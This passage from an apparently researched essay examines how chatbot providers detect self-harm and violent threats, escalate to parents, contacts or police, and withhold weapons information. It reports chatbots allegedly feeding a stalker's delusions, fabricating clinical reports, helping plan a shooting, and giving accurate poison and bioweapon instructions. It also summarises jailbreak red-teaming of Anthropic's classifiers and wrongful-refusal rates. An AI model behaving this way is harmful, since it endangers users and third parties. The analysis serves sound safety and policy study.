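GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on the standard test but slightly worse in long conversations, where about one in seven of its replies broke the policy. Terra, a cheaper model, did much better in long conversations. A provider that sent its most worrying long chats to Sol because it was the strongest of the three would have been better off using Terra.

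ChatGPT's real failure rate is much lower than these results suggest, because OpenAI designs the simulated users to be difficult and tests the models without the product's classifiers. OpenAI also had Sol rewrite the last reply in a sample of real conversations. Compared with GPT-5.5, Sol produced significantly more sexual content that broke the rules and significantly fewer bad replies about mental health, with no significant change in the other categories.

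The default model that most people used didn't improve much either. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), it scored 87.8% on the standard self-harm test, about the same as its predecessor (88.4%) and below the model before that (93.6%). OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tested the model with live users.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported significant gains on a test designed for the problem of the boy with the guitar. Typically, no single message in the test conversations reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. OpenAI also ran the test with "safety context", a safeguard that combines signals from different chats. For users under 18, Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories tested, including self-harm.

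All these scores measure whether a reply broke a rule. Mowshowitz objects in *GPT 5.5* (2026) that they don't measure whether the reply helped the user, which is what he cares about most. A chatbot that answered every disclosure with the same hotline paragraph might score very well.

### How many flags are wrong, and who would read them?

OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% makes it possible to work out roughly what detection on ChatGPT would involve. Take a billion weekly users, of whom 1.5 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that a classifier catches 90% of them, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the other 998.5 million:

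correct flags = 0.90 × 1.5 million = 1.35 million

wrong flags = 0.01 × 998.5 million ≈ 10 million

About 88% of the flags would be wrong. A reviewer who needs ten minutes per conversation and reads for 30 hours a week can check 180 flags a week, so checking every flag would take 63,000 reviewers. The next table shows what happens if the classifier makes fewer false alarms but still catches 90% of the users at risk.

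| False-positive rate | Correct flags per week | Wrong flags per week | Share wrong | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.35 million | 10 million | 88% | 63,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.35 million | 1 million | 43% | 13,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.35 million | 100,000 | 7% | 8,100 |

Better classifiers help a great deal at first, but even one that never raised a false alarm would need 7,500 people to review its correct flags. At this scale, the number of people who really are in distress becomes a bigger obstacle to human review than the classifier's mistakes.

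The example also shows why high accuracy means little when detecting a rare event. The Raines cite documentation in which OpenAI says its self-harm detection is up to 99.8% accurate. A classifier that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.85% of ChatGPT's users.

The prevalence figure is uncertain for the same reason. If OpenAI's measuring tool wrongly counted one user in 1,000, those errors would account for two-thirds of the reported total. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly.

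A provider can reduce the reviewers' work by having a more careful model reread each flagged conversation in full. If this second check dismissed 99% of the 10 million wrong flags and kept 90% of the correct ones, about 1.3 million flags would remain, more than nine in ten of them correct. A hundred reviewers could still read only 18,000 of them, or about one in 73. The second check would also fail to dismiss some of the novelist's false flags, because both models can mistake a convincing story for a real crisis.

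OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes human review on a much smaller scale. A "small team" reads the conversations that software flags as most serious, but only for adults who have chosen someone to receive alerts. OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour. Meeting that target requires staff on duty all night, when some of the worst conversations may take place.

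So the provider has to decide which few conversations a person will read. It can rank users by how much danger they appear to be in, but the ranking should decide only who gets a reviewer's attention first. NICE's warning that risk scales predict suicide poorly applies here too, and a chatbot company has less information than a clinician. Everyone the classifier flags should get the careful reply, the question about their safety and the refusal to discuss methods, none of which requires a reviewer.

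### What a company knows when it holds a flag

People usually say a company knows something when an employee responsible for the matter knows it. By that standard, OpenAI may have known nothing about Adam Raine. His parents' account of the flags doesn't mention any employee who read them, and the scores may have been stored in a database without anyone looking at them.

But under that standard, a provider could score every message, employ nobody to read the results and then plead ignorance. The legal test is therefore often what a company should have known from the information it had. Similarly, a landlord who connects his building's smoke alarms to an unstaffed office can't excuse a failure to respond by saying he didn't hear them.

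Treating every flag as knowledge of a crisis would be just as wrong. With a 1% false-positive rate, there is only about a one-in-eight chance that a flagged user is at risk. If a company had to act on each flag as though it were certain, it might alarm millions of families for no reason, or switch the classifier off to avoid the responsibility.

A fairer test is whether the company's response suited the probability of a crisis. A one-in-eight chance justifies a more careful reply, but hardly a police visit to someone's home. Repeated flags justify a stronger response. The scores alleged in the Raine case may not be true probabilities, and errors within one person's chats tend to be correlated, so nobody should simply multiply the scores. Still, 23 messages scored above 90% and a roughly tenfold rise in the weekly number of flagged messages would have justified a human review of the conversation.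 If the user had been writing a novel, the reviewer would probably have found out within minutes.

OpenAI cites the referrals as evidence that ChatGPT did what it should. It trains ChatGPT to make such referrals when a user seems to be at risk, so they are also a record of more than 100 times that ChatGPT responded to signs of danger. The model may well have only produced text, without reporting anything to the company, but OpenAI designed the system and could have made repeated referrals trigger a review.

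A company can also know about a danger without knowing who is at risk. By October 2025, OpenAI knew that more than a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in their messages to ChatGPT. It's less clear what it knew when Adam died that April. In August, it wrote that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards were less reliable in long interactions, but it gave no dates. If it already knew this by April, it had reason to look for users like Adam, even without knowing who they were.

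Once a reviewer has read a conversation and concluded that the user is in serious danger, the company clearly knows about the danger and has to decide whether to tell anyone else.

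## Telling parents, chosen contacts or the police

Escalation means passing a conversation to someone outside it. Whom a reviewer can tell depends largely on settings that someone chose before the crisis. OpenAI can alert a suicidal 16-year-old's mother if the girl has linked their ChatGPT accounts, or a suicidal 40-year-old's brother if the man has named him as a contact. Otherwise, OpenAI mostly relies on ChatGPT to keep encouraging the user to contact helplines and people they trust.

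According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that it directs suicidal users to professional help rather than reporting them to the police, but may report users who seem about to hurt someone else. Armed officers can stop an attacker, but they are not well placed to keep a suicidal user company and care for them.

### Alerts to parents and friends

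OpenAI began alerting parents in autumn 2025. When its software detects that a teenager with a linked account may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers examines the case. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* explains that if the reviewers see signs of "acute distress", the company contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out. OpenAI gives parents only the information they need to keep their child safe and doesn't show them the conversation. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that alerts would probably arrive hours after the software flagged the teenager, and that the police might receive some too.

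Adults can use Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026. A user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if software detects a serious concern about suicide, ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then read the chat. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asking them to check in. The message doesn't quote the chat, and it adds that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the user safe.

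The warning is the best part of this design. It gives the man a chance to ring his brother before OpenAI does, and no reviewer reads the chat unless ChatGPT has warned him. But he can remove his brother from the settings at any time, and the help page doesn't explain whether doing so after the warning would stop the alert.

Leaving out the conversation protects his privacy but makes the alert harder to act on. His brother can't tell whether he wrote about a plan for tonight or about how he felt ten years ago, and may have to decide immediately whether to leave work. OpenAI could add how urgent the reviewers thought the situation was, which would reveal little else.

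### When a provider calls the police

Reporting a user to the police involves more steps. OpenAI's reviewers first decide whether a flagged conversation is harmless, breaks the rules or needs a closer look. Investigators then assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date.

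Anthropic has published less about its procedure. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its privacy policy, which lets it give personal data to the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. This is broader than OpenAI's threshold, since the harm need not be imminent and may affect only property. Anthropic applies a stricter rule when the police ask for data without a warrant or other valid order than when it volunteers the data. Such a request must involve an emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm or death.

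OpenAI (2026) has a similar rule for such requests, and its *Trust & transparency* page reports 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. Google's and Meta's company-wide policies also let them disclose data to prevent death or serious injury, but don't explain when either company would report a chatbot conversation on its own initiative.

| Who hears | Published threshold | What they learn | Speed |
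|---|---|---|---|
| Parent linked to a ChatGPT account | signs of acute distress | that the teenager may be at risk, without a transcript | hours, according to reports at the launch |
| Trusted contact of a ChatGPT user | a serious safety concern about suicide | that suicide came up, without a transcript | OpenAI aims to finish its review within an hour |
| Police, from OpenAI | imminent and credible risk of harm to others | may include the user's messages | no published target |
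| Police, from Anthropic | good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm | may include personal data | no published target |

Anthropic reported at least two users to the police in 2026, both described in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). On a Friday afternoon in August, a man wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at nine the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. In late September, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a diary.

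It's hard to blame Anthropic for reporting either of them. But outsiders can't tell why the first report came more than three days after the threat, or which similar conversations Anthropic decided not to report. Brinsa objects that the company's policies cover what it may do but not who decides, how quickly or by what standard.

OpenAI reported making over 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that it gave no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. For a company with about a billion weekly users, that is roughly 15 referrals a week, or one for every 65 million users. The rate could be this low because OpenAI's threshold is high, because very few users make credible threats, or because its systems miss many who do, and the total doesn't show which.

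OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports about two cases. In one, police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His detention must have begun in June, so this referral wasn't one of the 200 from the third quarter.

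His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, that is a serious omission, because a user's messages alone might not show whether he typed out a plan unprompted or supplied each detail in answer to the chatbot's repeated questions.

### The duty that therapists have

American courts have dealt with a version of this problem since the 1970s. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

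Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they conclude, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else. They may have to warn the victim, tell the police or take some other step. Many other states have adopted versions of the rule, while some permit therapists to break a confidence but don't require it.

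Later California decisions limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), officials had released a boy who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeal court declined to hold a psychiatrist liable for not telling a patient's parents that she was suicidal. *Tarasoff* therefore gives little legal support to alerts about suicide, even if they are sensible.

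A chatbot provider resembles a therapist in some ways. People tell its chatbot things they tell nobody else. But the provider keeps a complete written record, which it can search for a victim's name in seconds, while a therapist relies on memory and notes.

But a therapist has agreed to treat the patient and has met him, often many times. She can ask what he meant, bring his next appointment forward or try to get him into hospital. A provider's reviewer reads a stranger's messages for a few minutes and has no clinical relationship with him. The therapist usually knows her patient's name and address too, while the provider may have only an email address and a rough location. A therapist with 30 patients may face a credible threat once in a career, but a provider with a billion users must expect threats every day, most of them from people who will never hurt anyone.

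The analogy is strongest when a trained employee has read the conversation, believes the threat and can tell who is in danger. The company then knows much of what Poddar's psychologist knew, and a court could reasonably expect it to act. An unread flag is a much weaker basis for a duty to act. OpenAI's criteria go further than *Tarasoff* in one respect, since they can lead to a report even when the user has named no victim.

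### Tumbler Ridge

In early 2026 an attacker carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. The company's vice-president of global policy explained why in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Software had flagged the account, and human reviewers considered both whether it broke the rules and whether to report it to the police. OpenAI did not report it because the reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning".

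Closing the account did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed the attacker's second account. The company found that account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria. Several months earlier it had consulted mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, and it no longer required users to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it would report them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June account if it discovered the account under the new criteria. But the letter doesn't mention any attempt to re-examine accounts banned under the old ones. If the change came before the shooting, as the dates suggest, re-examining the most serious bans might have led OpenAI to report this account to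 the police in time.

OpenAI also promised the Canadian government that it would set up direct contacts with the country's police, better detect returning users and regularly review its thresholds for automated flags. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not reported the account, according to OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*. Victims' families have sued the company, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Violence-Reporting-Failures-May-2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI employees had warned internally about unreported plans for violence, but it relies on unnamed sources.

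The decision was probably harder than it looks in hindsight. Outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers misread a clear plan or applied a bad rule to a vague one without seeing the attacker's messages. OpenAI may also have banned many people who wrote similar things and never hurt anybody.

Still, imminence was a poor test. People may plan a shooting for months, and a warning in June gives a school or a mental health team more time to help than a warning on the day of the attack. Imminence makes sense as a test for an officer deciding whether to break down a door. OraCore wants OpenAI to replace its "imminent and credible" threshold with a lower one that would lead to faster reports. OpenAI kept the phrase in its April 2026 policy, though it now interprets it more flexibly. OpenAI could instead report credible threats whether or not they seem imminent, and tell the police how urgent it thinks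 each one is.

### The Florida State University suits

OpenAI faces three suits in a federal court in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One plaintiff, whose husband died, claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She also argues that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

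OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. It also argues that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

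The argument about warning is fairly strong. In Tumbler Ridge, employees had reviewed the account months before the attack, whereas OpenAI denies that it could have known of the Florida gunman's plans. Florida law has also been less demanding than California's. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeal court declined to follow *Tarasoff* even for a psychiatrist. The state has since required psychiatrists to report some specific threats to the police, but that requirement doesn't cover chatbot companies.

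Even if OpenAI wins this argument, it won't have answered the whole case. Courts usually look for a special relationship before imposing a duty to warn about what someone else might do, because the law doesn't generally require strangers to rescue each other. But the widow also alleges that ChatGPT itself helped with the planning. If it did, the absence of a special relationship matters much less, because the complaint concerns what OpenAI's own system contributed.

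The plaintiffs have an easier task if ChatGPT counts as a product, because someone who sues over a defective product often doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. But this doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have warned anyone, since *Tarasoff* applies to therapists, who sell a service rather than a product.

### An alleged stalker's account

In the third dispute, an anonymous woman asked OpenAI for help before suing the company in April 2026 over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), she alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her and encouraged him to send her death threats. She also alleges that it produced false clinical reports portraying her as abusive, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

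OpenAI suspended the account on 8 April, the day it said it first learned of the situation, and she sued the next day. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the account's chat logs within four days. The order was temporary and kept in place a suspension OpenAI had already imposed, so it did not establish that the company had owed her anything earlier.

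She alleges that OpenAI's software disabled his account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a human reviewer decided the next day that this was a mistake, although the chat logs contained the names of people he was targeting. She later sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, and alleges that it failed to act. In January the police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and he left a mental health facility because of what her lawsuit calls a procedural failure by the state.

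If these allegations are true, the case fits *Tarasoff* better than either shooting does, because the possible victims were identifiable and one of them had contacted the company. She already knew that he was dangerous, so a warning would have added little. She needed OpenAI to stop helping him and to keep the evidence. Those steps go beyond a duty to warn but fall within a duty to protect.

Human review can also make a decision worse. Providers describe reviewers as a check on software that raises too many false alarms, but here a person allegedly overruled the software's correct decision. A provider could require a second reviewer to agree before restoring any account whose owner has written about harming named people.

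### The case against telling more people

A lower threshold would alert the police to more attackers, but also to many more harmless people. Suppose reviewers see 20,000 worrying conversations in a quarter, and 10 of these users will attack someone. With a high threshold, the provider reports 200 users, including 4 of the 10. With a lower one, it reports 5,000, including 7. The police then hear about three more attackers and 4,797 more people who would not have attacked anyone.

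The chance to stop three attacks may well justify 4,797 phone calls, but is much less likely to justify 4,797 visits by armed officers. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what the police do with a report, which varies from place to place and is outside the provider's control. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working with violence prevention experts on automated ways to intervene earlier, which might spare some users a visit.

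Police visits can be dangerous even when officers mean to help. The *Washington Post* identified 178 cases between 2019 and 2021 in which American officers shot and killed someone they had come to help. These cases are a tiny share of such calls, but they are a good reason not to send the police to every suicidal user whose conversation worries a reviewer.

Schools offer some evidence about false alarms. Many American districts use Gaggle, a service that monitors what pupils write on school accounts. In 2025 the Associated Press analysed more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle reported to the district of Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials had dismissed almost two-thirds, including over 200 false alarms caused by homework. Alerts from chatbots may be more accurate, because a long conversation reveals more than a line in an essay, but providers have not published the figures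 needed to check this.

An accurate alert can still reach the wrong person. A 15-year-old might be suicidal because her father has found out that she is gay and has threatened to throw her out. If he is the linked parent, OpenAI alerts him. The alert contains no transcript, which gives her some protection, but he may demand her phone and read the chat. The UN's children's rights committee has warned about cases like this, where the parent is the threat.

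Adults can use Trusted Contact to choose a friend or sister for OpenAI to alert, but OpenAI doesn't offer the feature to minors and directs them to parental controls instead. A teenager living with a hostile parent needs that choice more than most adults do. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. Reviewers who saw signs of abuse at home could then alert that person instead of the parent.

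Some users will also stop confiding in the chatbot. Therapists raised the same objection to *Tarasoff*. The economist Griffin Edwards tested it in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing American states before and after they required therapists to warn potential victims. He estimated that these laws increased homicides by 5%, perhaps because dangerous patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided dangerous patients. That figure is far from certain, because other changes in those states could account for some of the increase. But a teenager can avoid the alerts more easily than a patient can leave therapy, because she only has to open an account that her parents don't know about. If she is one of the many who have told nobody else, an alert system that frightens her into silence may leave her with no help.

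These objections have limits. Adam Raine allegedly told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts in two weeks. If he did, alerting his parents would have been worth a considerable loss of privacy and the risk that other teenagers might confide less.

### How well the alerts work

Parents can receive alerts about a teenager only if they have linked their accounts. Common Sense Media notes that teenagers without linked accounts still get the teenage version of ChatGPT, but nobody receives alerts about them. Torney (2025), in *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told the US Senate that only 37% of parents whose teenagers use AI chatbots know that they do. Common Sense Media also expects parental controls to do little for most families, because parents often find such controls on social media confusing or never turn them on.

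Those gaps multiply. Suppose that 37% of the parents know, that a third of those link their accounts, and that OpenAI detects 80% of crises on linked accounts:

0.37 × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 0.10

Alerts would then reach the parents of only one in ten teenagers in crisis, even though detection worked well. The last two numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, persuading parents to link accounts may do more good than improving the classifier.

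There are few direct tests. BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* describes a trial with a linked teenage account in which the alerts failed. BrightCanary sells monitoring software to parents, so it gains if they distrust OpenAI's alerts, and one tester can't show how often the alerts fail. OpenAI's announcements give no figures for how many alerts it has sent, how many were right or what happened afterwards.

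Anthropic publishes more about bans than about reports to the police. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 times and won about one appeal in ten. The bans cover every kind of violation, so the reversals don't show how often Anthropic misjudges a threat. The page also lists 15,079 reports about child sexual abuse and exploitation to the American clearinghouse for such cases, but gives no total for voluntary reports to the police about violence. An appeal can't undo a visit from the police the way it can restore an account banned by mistake.

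OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or any other specific figure. The most useful figures would come from following up each alert. A week after alerting a parent or trusted contact, OpenAI could ask them whether the user had been in danger and whether the alert had helped. Some wouldn't reply or wouldn't know, but the remaining answers would give the first rough estimate of how often these alerts are wrong.

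## Withholding information about pathogens, poisons and weapons

Some users ask chatbots for information that could be used to kill people, but make no threat that a reviewer could report. In July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about making poisons and biological weapons since the previous summer (summarised in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Some users received instructions that a high-school student could have followed. Experts in biology and terrorism later read the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but didn't tell the police.

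OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the questions were about poisons. It said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It also said it refers such users to the police when it sees a credible danger. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that no law required OpenAI to report any of them.

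Nobody outside the company knows how many dangerous answers ChatGPT gave. 이 (2026), in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*, a Korean account of the same report, notes that not everyone who asked got detailed instructions, and that some users may only have been testing the system. One user's purpose looked clearer. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) reports that this person expressed a wish to kill their parents after receiving a detailed guide to making a highly toxic substance. In 이's version, a user mentioned harming family members while still asking. If these are the same person, the order matters, because a chatbot that answers after such a remark has ignored a stated intention. If the remark comes after the answer, it is too late to withhold the information, and only a person outside the conversation can help.

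None of these accounts gives a user's age, so there is no public evidence that any of the users were minors. The phrase "high school" describes how easy the instructions were to follow, and someone who writes about killing their parents could be a minor or an adult.

### Are books more dangerous?

Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. Members of the jihadist group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, practised a lot and then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl suspects a good book on motocross would have helped them just as much.

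The companies give a similar defence. In April 2026, the *New York Times* published chatbot transcripts that had alarmed biosecurity experts. The Star's reprint, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), describes how the Stanford microbiologist David Relman tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company and "went cold" when it told him how to plan a massacre. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable harm in the real world.

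This defence, like the comparison with a library, is weaker when a chatbot tailors its help, for example by suggesting why a novice's experiment failed. Researchers have tested whether such help would get a novice much closer to a weapon, with mixed results.

### When a model needs stronger protection

Providers have to act before a model helps somebody build a weapon, so OpenAI and Anthropic define levels of dangerous ability in advance and add safeguards when a model reaches one, or when they can't rule out that it has.

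OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could help a novice produce a known threat, and "Critical" if it could help an expert create a new one. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected its next models to be capable of such "novice uplift". OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, was more worried about people copying threats that experts already understood than about new ones. That July, OpenAI applied High safeguards for the first time, to ChatGPT Agent, as a precaution.

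The system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, keeps the model at High. OpenAI gave Astra four written tests for this level and compared the results with scores it had collected from experts.

| Test | Score that suggests High ability | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
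| Correcting published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column probably overstates what models can do, because a model may refuse a question it couldn't have answered. But without the adjustment for refusals, the scores would understate the ability of a model that refuses often. Astra passes three of the four tests with the adjustment and two without it.

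OpenAI also gave Astra four tests of its ability to predict or design new biology, and Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all of them. OpenAI admits that it is hard to know where to set these thresholds. It chose them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, so the boundary between High and Critical is partly a matter of judgement.

A level also protects people only if the company applies it consistently. According to The Decoder, the *Journal* reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the model's release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting the framework itself in August 2026. The rewrite followed concerns about hacking, but it could also change what High means in biology.

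Anthropic's equivalent is AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its safeguards are meant to prevent misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had this ability. When it revised the underlying policy in February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had continued to improve the ASL-3 safeguards.

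### How the safeguards work together

OpenAI first trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, then adds classifiers in two stages. A fast one checks whether a conversation concerns biology or chemistry. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the kind of help the reply would give and blocks the reply if the risk is high. For some uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity looks dangerous, the system pauses the reply until a separate check clears or blocks it.

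The cheap first stage saves money because only a small share of conversations reaches the expensive one. OpenAI also trains the model and the classifiers separately, so a request that gets past one is less likely to get past the others.

These layers still let some answers through, and OpenAI accepts this. It expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so its aim is to obstruct the whole project. Suppose that an attacker needs 12 separate answers. Each attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban and otherwise has a 20% chance of success. Then:

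chance of one answer before a ban = 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.05) ≈ 0.79

chance of all twelve = 0.79¹² ≈ 0.06

The safeguards look poor when judged by a single answer, but much better over the whole project. That calculation assumes a ban is final, however, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account after being banned.

The strategy also works better for pathogens than for poisons, because a poisoner may need only one or two answers, and in this example he would probably get them. Since most of the questions in the *Journal*'s report concerned poisons, a provider can't rely on wearing such users down. It must limit the first reply more strictly and respond to any sign that the user has a victim in mind.

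Account enforcement lets the provider act on what it learns over time. For accounts that OpenAI considers high risk, Astra can switch to a stricter setting and refuse a wider range of "dual-use" questions, meaning those that could serve either medicine or weapons. The next step is to ban the account. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* shows that scientific credentials don't always protect an account.

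AI companies can loosen these limits for vetted users who need more help. OpenAI's Trusted Access to Biology Research programme gives life-science organisations some dual-use help that ordinary users can't get, but OpenAI still monitors the conversations and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Anthropic can also exempt vetted customers from some of its restrictions. Vetting can distinguish a vaccine laboratory from somebody pretending to work in one, which no classifier can do when both ask the same question about a virus.

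These safeguards work only on models that the company runs itself. Pearl worries that developers will copy the abilities of today's best models into cheap ones that anybody can download, and that users will then remove the safeguards. A provider's refusals may therefore delay the danger more than they permanently prevent it. The delay is still useful if governments use it to get better vaccines and stricter checks by the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

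### Anthropic's classifier results

Anthropic has published the most complete figures on the effectiveness and drawbacks of such classifiers. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. One classifier checked the user's messages, and another checked the reply as the model wrote it.

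The team first invited outsiders to attack an early version. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that makes a model answer all the forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. The team then built a lighter version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated attacks. When Anthropic put this version online for a week in February 2025, four people got through all eight stages of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

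*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that needs less computation. Its classifiers evaluate each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a reply may look harmless on its own. A very lightweight check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic, and a stronger classifier examines only what that check flags.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Wrongful refusals | Extra computing |
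|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers | 86% of 10,000 generated attacks | not applicable | none |
| First classifiers, early 2025 | 4.4% of the same attacks | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
| Newer classifiers, January 2026 | one serious weakness in about 198,000 human attempts | 0.05% of ordinary traffic | about 1% |

The two generations were tested against different attacks, so the table can't show exactly how much better the newer one is at blocking them. The fall in cost is clearer, and probably more important for the public. A provider has little excuse for not spending 1% more on every conversation, though it may hesitate to spend a quarter more.

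The overall rate of wrongful refusals understates the problem for some users, because the refusals don't fall evenly. If one request in 200 concerned biology and all the wrongful refusals fell on those requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the classifiers block 10% of harmless biology questions. Most users would never notice, but a microbiologist might give up on the product within a week. Anthropic could show how often this group is wrongly refused by publishing the rate for biologists alone.

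### How much chatbots help novices

The best way to measure uplift is to give some people a chatbot and others only the internet, and compare how well they do. The first trials found little uplift. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked small teams to plan a biological attack over seven weeks. Experts saw no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a language model. OpenAI then ran a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

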